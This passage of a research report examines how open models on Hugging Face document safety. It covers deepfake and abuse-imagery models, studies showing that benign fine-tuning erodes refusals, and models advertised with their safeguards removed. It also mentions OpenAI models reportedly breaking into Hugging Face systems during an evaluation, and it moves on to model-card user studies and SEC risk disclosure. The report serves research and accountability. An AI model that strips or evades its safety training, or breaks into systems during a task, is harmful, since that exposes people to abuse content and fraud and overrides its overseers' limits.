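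Newer incident data show a similar pattern. In MIT's tracker, malicious use is now the largest category, ahead of model failures, and most of it is fraud and manipulation. Fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from a lack of capability or robustness fell. The tracker doesn't independently confirm the pattern, because it has the same reporting biases as the underlying database and uses a language model to classify incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of this classification on only 10 incidents, in which most of the language models matched two human experts' final choice of main category about as often as the experts had initially agreed with each other.

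### The search for incidents caused by community models

None of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 has a title that names a community model. ChatGPT appears in 11 of the titles and Waymo's robotaxis in seven. Hugging Face appears in one, for an incident in which OpenAI models reportedly broke into its production systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Community models may still cause harm that incident records don't trace to them. Dozens of the incident titles in the AI Incident Database describe something only as "purportedly" made with AI, and a person harmed by a fake image usually sees only the image, not the model that produced it. The database has a page called *Unnamed deepfake technology developers* for cases where nobody has identified the developer.

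There is more evidence about what the models are for. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the public metadata of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. They found almost 35,000 models designed to produce images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models they examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women, and many had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

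Civitai banned AI models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many of these uploaders almost certainly foresaw misuse, since it was the model's purpose, so they have little reason to list it as a risk. Readers may learn more from the name or tags of such a model than from its risk section.

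The closest thing to a traced incident is a test from June 2026. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined the models behind the top image-editing Spaces, which are apps that run on Hugging Face's website. The researchers gave each of the nine models an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress them, and seven complied. The sample is small. Spaces can run models from large companies or hobbyists, so the result concerns models on the site in general rather than those from either group.

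The test involved no real victim, but it soon entered the public record of AI harms. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry about it, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). On July 30, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face, citing the result and asking what the company is doing to protect women and children.

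Child protection organizations have linked harm to openly available models as a group. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material, states in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that offenders immediately began using several open-source video generators released in 2025. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models. They also cite a survey in which 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added only 12 entries worldwide on synthetic sexual imagery between May and July 2026.

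### Child safety in the documentation of image and video generators

Kale and colleagues also checked whether developers document this risk. They chose 14 widely used image and video generators from public rankings and looked for a model card or a system card (a similar document about a whole product) for each. They then recorded whether the card reported any evaluation related to children, sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material.

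Five of the 14 image and video generators had no public card: Grok Imagine, Luma, Midjourney, Pika and Runway Gen 4.5. Among the nine that did, only OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 had cards with dedicated sections on child safety. The card for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 covered explicit content but not child safety. The other six cards, including those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, covered neither.

These are mostly company products, so the check doesn't measure community models. It still matters for them because anyone can download and fine-tune FLUX.1 and SDXL (a version of Stable Diffusion), two of the models whose cards had nothing on child safety. Hawkins and colleagues found that people had built deepfake models from both the Flux and Stable Diffusion families. Someone who adapts FLUX.1 or SDXL has no child-safety results in the original card to compare with their own model's.

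Kale and colleagues caution that a developer may have safeguards without documenting them. Test results are also lacking partly because deliberately generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even for a safety test, so developers either test related but lawful content or avoid such testing. They could still disclose whether they have searched their training data for abuse material, and Kale and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require this disclosure.

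More detailed cards could also do harm. If a card revealed that a model had no child-safety safeguards, a careful company could avoid it, but an offender could seek it out. Kale and colleagues argue that disclosing safeguards is effective only if developers cannot release a model without them.

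## What safety tests of fine-tuned models show that cards leave out

In safety tests, fine-tuned models often comply with more harmful requests than their base models do, even when nobody trained them on harmful material. The size of the change varies widely, and some fine-tuned models are safer than their base models. A reader therefore can't tell how a particular fine-tuned model behaves from the base model's test results or from a general safety note on the new model's card.

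### Why a base model's results may not carry over

Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They often publish the second version under a name ending in "Instruct" or "Chat". Fine-tuning trains the model further, on data that may not include any refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals after fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting, an old problem in machine learning in which training on a new task damages what a model learned for an earlier one. In the paper's tests, Llama 2 and Mistral models gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning on school mathematics, on judging the sentiment of sentences, and on computer code.

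In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, and both models became more likely to respond harmfully. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes later work in which training examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most. An uploader checking the data for dangerous content would be unlikely to notice that risk.

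Fine-tuned models can also lose safety suddenly. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and scored the safety of its responses throughout training. Early on, the weights moved quickly in a direction associated with harmful behaviour, but the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The score then dropped below 1.0, even though the weights were moving more slowly. An uploader who tested the model halfway through training could miss most of the decline.

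Fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, but they still seem to distinguish these from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In every version, even those that complied with most harmful requests, a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of request using the model's internal activity.

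### How much results vary between runs

The effect also appears in larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness rose substantially after fine-tuning on Dolly in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their harmfulness scores afterwards were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fraser and colleagues examined how much such results depend on chance. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model five times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They then gave each version 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set. Harmful compliance rose in every case, but by different amounts. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model complied with 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

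Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions raised harmful compliance far less than training it on the new answers. This suggests that most of the increase came from the content of the new answers rather than from retraining itself.

Fraser and colleagues describe both of their starting models as instruction-tuned, but they link to repositories called Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, without "Instruct" in the names, so it is unclear which versions they used. Llama-3.2-1B is Meta's version without instruction training. If the team used it, some of the rise in compliance may come from the model learning to follow instructions in general rather than losing its safety training. The variation between seeds is still informative.

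### Tests of models found on Hugging Face

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They chose derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and compared each with the official instruction-tuned model in its family. Their safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over five test sets. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote.

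| Uploaded model | Purpose | Safety note on card | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.2-1B family* | | | |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | No | +6.2 |
| APIGen-FC | Using software tools | Yes | −1.1 |
| Abliterated | Refusals removed | Yes | −1.9 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 |
| code-instruct | Programming | No | −3.1 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Using software tools | No | −5.7 |
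| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | Yes | −14.2 |
| *Qwen3-1.7B family* | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using software tools | Yes | +18.5 |
| DynaGuard | Screening content | Yes | +0.5 |
| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful data | No | −2.7 |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | No | −13.5 |

Eight of the 11 models scored lower than the official model. The six with a safety note on the card averaged almost no change, while the five without one fell by about 4 points on average. That difference means little with so few models. The notes also didn't predict individual results, which ranged from 14 points worse to 18 points better among models with a note. Han and Takahashi call safety notes "a poor prior", or a poor basis for guessing how a model will behave.

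Qwen3-1.7B-FC improved the most at resisting harmful requests, but its score for accepting harmless ones fell by about 30 points. A card that gave only the safety score would make this model look much better than its base and would omit that it had become far more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The largest drop may partly reflect a mistake about which base model was used. Aegis-SFT-DPO lost 14 points, which is surprising because its uploader had trained it on a content-safety dataset. Han and Takahashi also measured how far each model's weights, in one layer, were from those of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The version from before instruction training differed by 18.3 percent, as did Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct. The other five Llama derivatives differed by only 0.9 to 3.8 percent. The uploaders of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct probably started from the earlier version, which never had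 the Instruct model's safety training.

Aegis-SFT-DPO scored 14.2 points below the Instruct model but 3.3 points above the earlier version. If it started from the earlier version, its safety training may have helped. Han and Takahashi report a mean fall of 4.9 points for the Llama family, but they count the earlier version itself as one of the fine-tuned models. The five derivatives that probably did start from the Instruct model fell by only 0.9 points on average.

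Results for medical models are also mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares two published medical models with the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 pairs of medical and general models, and in seven pairs the medical model committed fewer safety violations. The average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

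*TRIDENT* (2025), which covers finance, medicine and law, describes legal models that treated unethical requests as questions from a client and offered workarounds. A general test of dangerous requests might not reveal this behaviour. *TRIDENT* does not establish that fine-tuning caused it, because the paper mostly compares the models with other models rather than with their own base models.

### How many of these cards mention safety

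To choose their models, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters from four families with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They kept the 1,298 cards that contained words about fine-tuning or safety and had a language model check what each one documented:

| Documented on the card | Cards | Share of 2,688 models |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,067 | 40% |
| Training method | 1,060 | 39% |
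| Training dataset | 362 | 13% |
| Safety-related intent or measures | 147 | 5% |
| All four | 65 | 2% |

Among 3,353 derivatives of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 324 cards (10 percent) documented safety. These shares are higher than the roughly 2 percent in the site-wide audits, but the criterion was broad. Among the models chosen for testing, a statement that the uploader had removed refusals counted as a safety note. The check did not cover whether the uploader had tested safety after fine-tuning, so the share of cards that report such a test could be much smaller.

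### What passes from one card to the next

Laufer and colleagues found that a base model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. The shorter card is not necessarily worse, because the uploader can link to the original instead of copying it. A link is enough for facts that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, such as the base model's training data, but not for safety results, which fine-tuning can change.

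Restrictions on use can also disappear. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that 15 percent of the derivatives had a different licence from their parent. Most of the changes were to more permissive licences. The licence for Google's Gemma models restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When uploaders changed it, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Someone who reads only the derivative's page may never learn that the original developer had ruled out a use.

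Few people make the effort to trace a model back to its origin. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use them for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*. Undocumented base models were an obstacle for 40 percent of the publishers and 45 percent of the users. Fewer than a third of each group had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. Only 24 percent of publishers and 15 percent of users verified a base model by auditing it or inspecting its weights. This kind of check casts doubt on the origin of Aegis-SFT-DPO.

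### Six facts a reader would need

The tests suggest six facts that would let a reader judge whether a fine-tuned model has kept its base model's safety behaviour:

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base model | Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct differ by 17 points in safety score |
| What the training changed, with its data and method | Harmless data can weaken refusals, and some data do so more than others |
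| Whether anyone tested safety again | The base model's results may no longer apply |
| The new result beside the base model's | A score alone does not reveal a decline |
| Test conditions, including the requests, settings, judge and number of runs | Changing only the random seed moved one result by 9 points |
| Whether the training data included another model's outputs | Biases and refusal habits can pass between models |

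Readers may have to guess whether a model's training data include another model's answers. The card for Sushi-Coder lists a training dataset with "claude-4.5-opus" in its name, which suggests that the data include answers from Anthropic's Claude, but the name is weak evidence.

Training details also help explain differences between models with the same base. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compares two community versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The German version produced less toxic text than the original, and the Chinese version produced more. Users could not easily have predicted this without full information about the training data and settings.

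All six facts fit in a short note. This one is invented:

> We fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 recipes written by people. We then ran the 440 SORRY-Bench requests three times with no system prompt and scored the responses with the benchmark's own judge. Our model complied with 190 requests on average, and the original model with 120.

An uploader who has not run any tests can still supply four of the facts: the base version, the training, the use of other models' outputs, and a statement that nobody tested safety after fine-tuning. That statement would take one line and would warn readers not to rely on the base model's results.

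### How far the tests reach

Han and Takahashi's main comparison covers only two families of very small models. They also chose models by hand, mostly ones whose cards had more documentation than usual, so the results may not hold for the many models with nearly empty cards. Researchers test small models partly because larger ones take more time and hardware, which is the reason *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) gives for testing only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The declines in 32-billion-parameter models suggest that size alone offers no protection, but there is much less evidence on the largest open-weight models.

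The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), which included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Using the same prompt makes the comparison fair, but a model that refuses only when told to will look safer than it would without the prompt. They also used fixed lists of requests, whereas a determined user can keep rewording a request until it works. But a finished product may have filters that block a harmful answer before anyone sees it.

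The scoring is uncertain as well. Han and Takahashi found that their three judges all agreed on only about 22 percent of responses in a check on modified versions of the models, and they advise readers to trust the direction of a result more than its exact size. A response can also count as compliant without being harmful. Fraser and colleagues describe one that their judge scored as fulfilling a hateful request although the text was essentially harmless. These tests can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but they do not measure how many people the change would hurt.

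### Models advertised as having no safeguards

Some uploaders weaken refusals on purpose and say so. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's article in the AI publication Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a larger count of 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies for January 2024 to March 2026. 10a Labs searched for dozens of terms and used a language model to sort the results, so it could find models that lacked the usual tags.

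These cards disclose the most important safety fact about the model, sometimes in specific terms. One uploader advertises that a model refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, a figure that would be a serious warning on an ordinary card.

There is direct evidence that such labels help these models spread. 10a Labs found that one account selected models by words in their names and metadata that indicated missing safeguards, then published 936 compressed copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts that account's models, but copies by other accounts can remain available even if it removes the original, so a takedown may have little effect.

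Defenders of these models argue that a missing safeguard does not imply a harmful purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". Data on how people use the models gives this view some support. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75 percent were ambiguous, meaning they could have had either legitimate or harmful uses. General chatbots were the most common type overall. The ambiguous applications are not necessarily harmless, and the classification covers only what the software appears to be for, not what people did with it.

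Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering ready-made models to everyone. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for cyberattacks, and in October it removed one whose name advertised that purpose. Other models by the same uploader, advertised as unrestricted, were still available in November.

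The label is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because two very different models would carry the same one on Hugging Face. The first, the small model with its refusals removed in Han and Takahashi's test, scored only 1.9 points below its base, though the system prompt telling it to refuse may have hidden part of the change. The second is a version of GLM-5.3, a much more capable open-weight model, without its safety restrictions. Stokel-Walker reports that it complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests.

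## What interviews and experiments show about writing and reading cards

Few uploaders write a safety note, though an honest one can be as short as one line. In interviews and surveys, developers say risk sections are hard to write, suitable tests are hard to find, and admitting weaknesses brings them little benefit. Experiments suggest that prompts may lead some authors to write about ethics and that a fuller card may bring a model more downloads. They do not show that people who read a fuller card use the model more safely.

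### Why risk sections stay empty

Hugging Face asked eight people in different jobs, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, which parts of a model card were easiest to write. Its *User Studies* reports that they agreed the sections on uses and on limitations and risks were the hardest. They ranked the risk section second among those they would read first, but this is weak evidence of interest because their answers closely followed the order in which the survey listed the sections. When asked what they needed to know about a model, three named its task, two its training and two how to run it. Bias and limitations seem to have come up only once.

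Longer interviews help explain why the risk section is so difficult. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The developers struggled to work out which model properties they could feasibly measure, and the available tests often missed the risks that mattered. A developer can check a model that sorts film reviews against the right answers, but there is no agreed set of right answers for testing whether a chatbot is biased.

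The developers were also unsure who should report bias and unsuitable uses. The original developer doesn't know what others will do with the model, while someone who fine-tunes it may assume the original developer has covered its risks. If each leaves the work to the other, nobody reports how fine-tuning changed the model's safety.

Many uploaders also lack the expertise, since few hobbyists can call on the lawyer or ethicist whose help Hugging Face considers necessary.

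People also get little reward for the effort. In earlier studies summarized by Tang and colleagues, company staff generally knew what good documentation should contain but had too little time, incentive or support from managers to write it. Volunteers on open-source software projects often put documentation off because they enjoy it less than coding. Uploaders do have one reason to write a card. As a respondent to Hugging Face's survey put it, "If you don't write one, nobody will use your model." But an uploader can attract users with clear instructions and good test scores and still leave the risk section blank. Competition for high scores may even discourage risk reporting, since Chakraborti and colleagues found less of it among the more accurate models on a public leaderboard.

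Some developers worry that candour will put users off. Tang and colleagues interviewed one who asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses, and another whose company put efficiency figures it could advertise ahead of safety tests. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes an earlier study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. This reluctance makes sense when most other cards don't discuss risks, because a reader comparing two models may take a blank risk section as a good sign.

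These interviews can't show how common each reason is. Tang and colleagues also chose developers with experience of documenting models, so the interviews leave out the many uploaders who let software publish a card and may never have thought about the risk section.

### Prompts for authors

After its survey, Hugging Face began putting suggested text into risk sections. It based the suggestions on limitations already listed in the cards of popular models of the same type, and supplied default wording if the author had not specified a type. It also used its new templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models. Hugging Face reports that the suggestions increased the number of cards, but a higher count doesn't show whether authors added anything of their own. Most risk sections on the site were still unfilled in July 2024.

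In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues also found that promoting a standard format achieved little. They compared 50 popular Hugging Face cards with the documentation of 30 GitHub projects that never mentioned model cards, and found similar amounts of information in both. Only one of the Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias.

Bhat and colleagues thought reminders would work better while people were still building a model. They made DocML, an add-on for the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one when the user points at its title, and links to good examples. When the user exports the card, DocML flags any sections that are still empty.

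In a test of DocML, eight people were randomly assigned to use it and eight to work without it. All 16 had shared a model before. Everyone received a notebook with a poor model card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In one, they chose between two models and completed the card for their choice. In the other, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. The third described the sensitive information the model used and how it might affect two groups of people. Those without DocML wrote mostly about performance.

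This is weak evidence that the prompts worked. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task, although the researchers had asked everyone in that group to watch a video about it beforehand.

DocML did not make the cards more accurate either. Bhat and colleagues planted three mistakes in the card, such as a training setting that did not match the code. The eight people with DocML corrected nine mistakes in total, compared with ten for the eight without it.

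Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. In ordinary work, a reminder might help more because people would otherwise forget, or less because they would learn to ignore it. It could prompt an author to mention a known fact, such as the use of race as an input, but not to report the result of a safety test that nobody had run.

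### What readers understand

Even a completed card may not tell its readers much. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) asked 20 analysts to think aloud while reading a real Hugging Face card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. The analysts used machine learning at work, in fields such as finance and education, but had no university training in it.

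Almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into general categories, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure of their answer.

The analysts had trouble partly because the model was a fine-tuned version of another, so they had to combine information from two cards. A reader who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model has kept its base model's safety behaviour has to do the same, and the material is harder.

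The text on ethics and safety gave readers little to act on. One analyst asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another pointed out that a machine-learning specialist might read "bias" as a statistical term unrelated to discrimination. Crisan and colleagues also interviewed ten experts in language models, ethics and related fields. One called such statements about bias a "cop-out" because they amount to saying that "there is some bias somewhere". Two others wanted cards to state whether anyone had tested for bias.

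Crisan and colleagues then showed the analysts a new version of the card with plainer language, a short summary, warnings about unreliable results, and a box for trying their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every analyst saw the ordinary card first.

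The new version did less for safety. It included sample sentences about sensitive subjects, but only four analysts thought these could start a discussion about ethics. Two analysts objected to giving readers more safety guidance because it might make readers feel safer than they were.

Questions from the public suggest that most readers want information about topics other than safety. *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* covers 11,278 discussions on Hugging Face in which users asked about a model. They mostly asked about technical details and how to fix problems. A card that followed a standard template could have answered 42.5 percent of the questions. Interest in safety is probably higher than these discussions suggest, since someone who decides a model is too risky can leave without asking anything.

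### Whether fuller cards bring more downloads

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding a detailed card makes people download a model more. They chose 42 models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words and spent about 40 minutes on each. In that time, someone could gather existing information about a model but could hardly test its safety.

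For comparison, the team randomly selected 92 other models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the new cards. To keep the most downloaded models from dominating the results, they divided each model's weekly downloads by its earlier average.

They analysed the results with difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one:

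> effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as growth in the site's traffic. The comparison is valid only if downloads in the two groups would have changed by the same proportion without the new cards.

| Week the cards went up | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change in comparison models |
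|---|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| November 14, 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

Downloads grew no faster in the batch of 26 than in the comparison group. In the batch of 16, they rose by 29 percent, significantly more than in the comparison group, but the interval is wide, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

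With only 16 models in one batch, a few that happened to become popular could have raised its average considerably. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the batch of 26, because people download fewer models then. The holiday does not explain why the batches differed, though, because it fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads.

The average effect also depends heavily on how the two results are weighted. If all 42 models count equally, downloads rose by about 12 percent. If the more precise result gets more weight, as researchers usually do when combining studies, the rise is about 3 percent. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that a detailed card can attract users, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

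More downloads are not evidence of safer use. The new cards changed many things at once, including descriptions of the model and instructions for running it, so the risk text may have had no effect on downloads. A good warning should sometimes reduce them. If a hospital programmer reads that a model is unsuitable for medical questions and chooses another, the card has worked, but the model has one fewer user. If clearer instructions also attract ten hobbyists, total downloads still rise, which hides that loss. Download counts also don't show what people do with the model afterwards.

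*Learning From the Best*, a much larger study with the same limitation, compares the most popular 10 percent of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular 80 percent. The popular models' cards were longer and had more code examples and more links to research papers and GitHub. Developers may write more about a model because it already has many users, so the comparison can't show that longer cards made the models popular. The study analyzed 31 characteristics but not whether a card discussed risks.

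### Whether risk reports change which model people choose

A limited search found no study in which a model card changed which model people used in real work or how they deployed it. The closest evidence comes from trials in which people made hypothetical choices. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary risk sections with reports from software they had developed, also called RiskRAG. The software looks for similar models' cards and related incidents, then uses a language model to draft a list of risks with possible uses and precautions.

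Sixteen AI developers helped design the report in five rounds of individual sessions, and it was revised after each round. They said they usually concentrated on technical information and often overlooked the risk sections. They wanted the most important risks first, examples of real uses, and advice on what to do. One wanted a short summary at the top because "people have short attention spans".

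In the first trial, 50 developers in the United States each read a RiskRAG report on one text-generating model and the original risk sections for another. After reading the first document, they wrote an email asking a manager to approve the model for a chatbot that would help screen job applicants. They had to explain its risks as well as its benefits.

Of the 50 developers, 74 percent preferred the RiskRAG report. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and 4.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them, compared with 3.40 and 3.08 for the original sections. The RiskRAG report did not score significantly higher for relevance to the hiring task, although its designers had set out to connect risks to particular uses. The trial couldn't show whether either document would have made someone reject a model, because every developer had to argue for using it.

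The later trial did involve a choice. The participants were 38 developers, 40 designers of digital products, and 37 people in media and communications, 115 in all. Each person made two choices, one between models that describe images and one between models that transcribe speech. Each choice had four steps:

1. They read descriptions of two models and the task, then chose a model and explained why.
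2. They read about a real incident, such as a transcription model inventing violent language during pauses in speech.
3. They read either the original risk sections or the RiskRAG reports for both models.
4. They kept or changed their choice and explained their decision.

Everyone used the original sections for one choice and RiskRAG for the other. With RiskRAG, 82 percent of the developers changed their choice, compared with 76 percent with the original sections. Among the designers, 70 percent did so with RiskRAG and 62 percent with the original sections. These differences amount to about two developers and three designers, and Rao and colleagues report no test of whether they could be due to chance. The media professionals were no more likely to change their choice with RiskRAG.

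Most people changed their minds whichever document they read. The risk sections may not have persuaded them, because everyone had also just read about an incident, which may have been enough to make them reconsider. The trial had no group that read about the incident without any risk information, so its results cannot separate the two influences. Changing models was not necessarily an improvement, because Rao and colleagues had deliberately chosen pairs with comparable strengths and risks.

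RiskRAG had a clearer effect on how people explained their choices. Three of the researchers scored the explanations by counting the risks and precautions mentioned and judging the quality of the argument. Developers and designers scored significantly higher after reading RiskRAG reports, but the improvement among media professionals could have been due to chance. Part of the gain may have come from the reports giving readers more risks and precautions to repeat.

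Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG than with the other kind of document, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to more careful thought, though people did not take significantly longer to decide with RiskRAG.

In this trial, developers were also less likely to prefer RiskRAG (58 percent) than designers (63 percent) or media professionals (70 percent). Some of those who preferred the original sections said that ordinary text explained the risks in more detail, and others were used to it.

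## What company filings show about mandatory risk disclosure

Researchers know little about what people do after reading a model card, but they can use stock market data to see what investors do after a company publishes its annual report. US companies have had to describe their risks in those reports since 2005. Investors seem to learn most from risk sections that give specific facts or differ from the previous year's. The sections have become longer and more generic, partly because general warnings help companies defend themselves in court.

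### The US rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies that sell shares to the public. It had long required them to list risks in a prospectus, the document for people considering newly issued shares. In 2005 it extended the requirement to Item 1A of the annual report, which companies file on Form 10-K. A rule called Item 105 sets out what belongs in that section. Each entry, called a risk factor, describes something that could harm the business, such as the loss of a large customer. Smaller companies are exempt.

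Paul Atkins backed the rule as an SEC commissioner. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026), he recalled that he and his colleagues had imagined two or three pages of risk factors about what kept managers up at night. Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, says risk factors have become one of the longest parts of the average annual report, "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

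The SEC (2020) announced amendments in August 2020 that were meant to make the sections shorter and more specific. They took effect that November and made four main changes:

- Companies must disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The old wording asked for the "most significant" ones.
- They must group related risks under headings.
- If they include risks that could apply to any company, they must put them last, under the heading "General Risk Factors".
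- If the section runs to more than 15 pages, they must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report.

The rule discourages generic risks but does not ban them.

### How researchers measure generic text

Studies of thousands of filings need a definition of boilerplate that software can apply. Here are two invented risk factors from the same imaginary carmaker:

> We depend on third-party suppliers, and any disruption in supply could materially harm our business.

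> In 2025 we bought 62 percent of our battery cells from Corvane Energy's plant in Ohio.

The usual measure of specificity comes from Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*. They used software that recognizes the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money. Specificity is the number of these items divided by the number of words:

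> specificity = specific items ÷ total words

The first sentence has 15 words and no specific items, so it scores zero. The second has 16 words and four items (2025, 62 percent, Corvane Energy and Ohio), so it scores 4 ÷ 16, or 25 percent.

Boilerplate measures are based on shared wording. Software collects every four-word phrase in a large set of reports and marks the ones that many companies use. It then counts all the words in any sentence that contains a marked phrase. "Materially harm our business" would very likely be marked, and all 15 words of the first sentence would then count as boilerplate. The second sentence probably contains no marked phrase.

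Other measures compare a report with the same company's report from the year before. One counts the fewest edits needed to turn the old text into the new. *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a company that changes "We expect demand to increase" to "we expect worldwide demand to increase", which is one edit because it adds one word. If the carmaker bought 71 percent of its cells from Corvane in 2026, its second sentence would need two edits, one for the year and one for the percentage, while its first could stay the same for decades.

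Each measure can mislead. "Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002" has at least two specific items in seven words, so it scores higher than the sentence about battery cells, although it describes no risk. A measure based on long phrases repeated from last year would count the battery sentence as old text, because everything after "percent" is the same, even though the carmaker has become more dependent on one plant. These errors matter less when averaging over thousands of companies than when judging one filing.

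### Whether investors learn from the text

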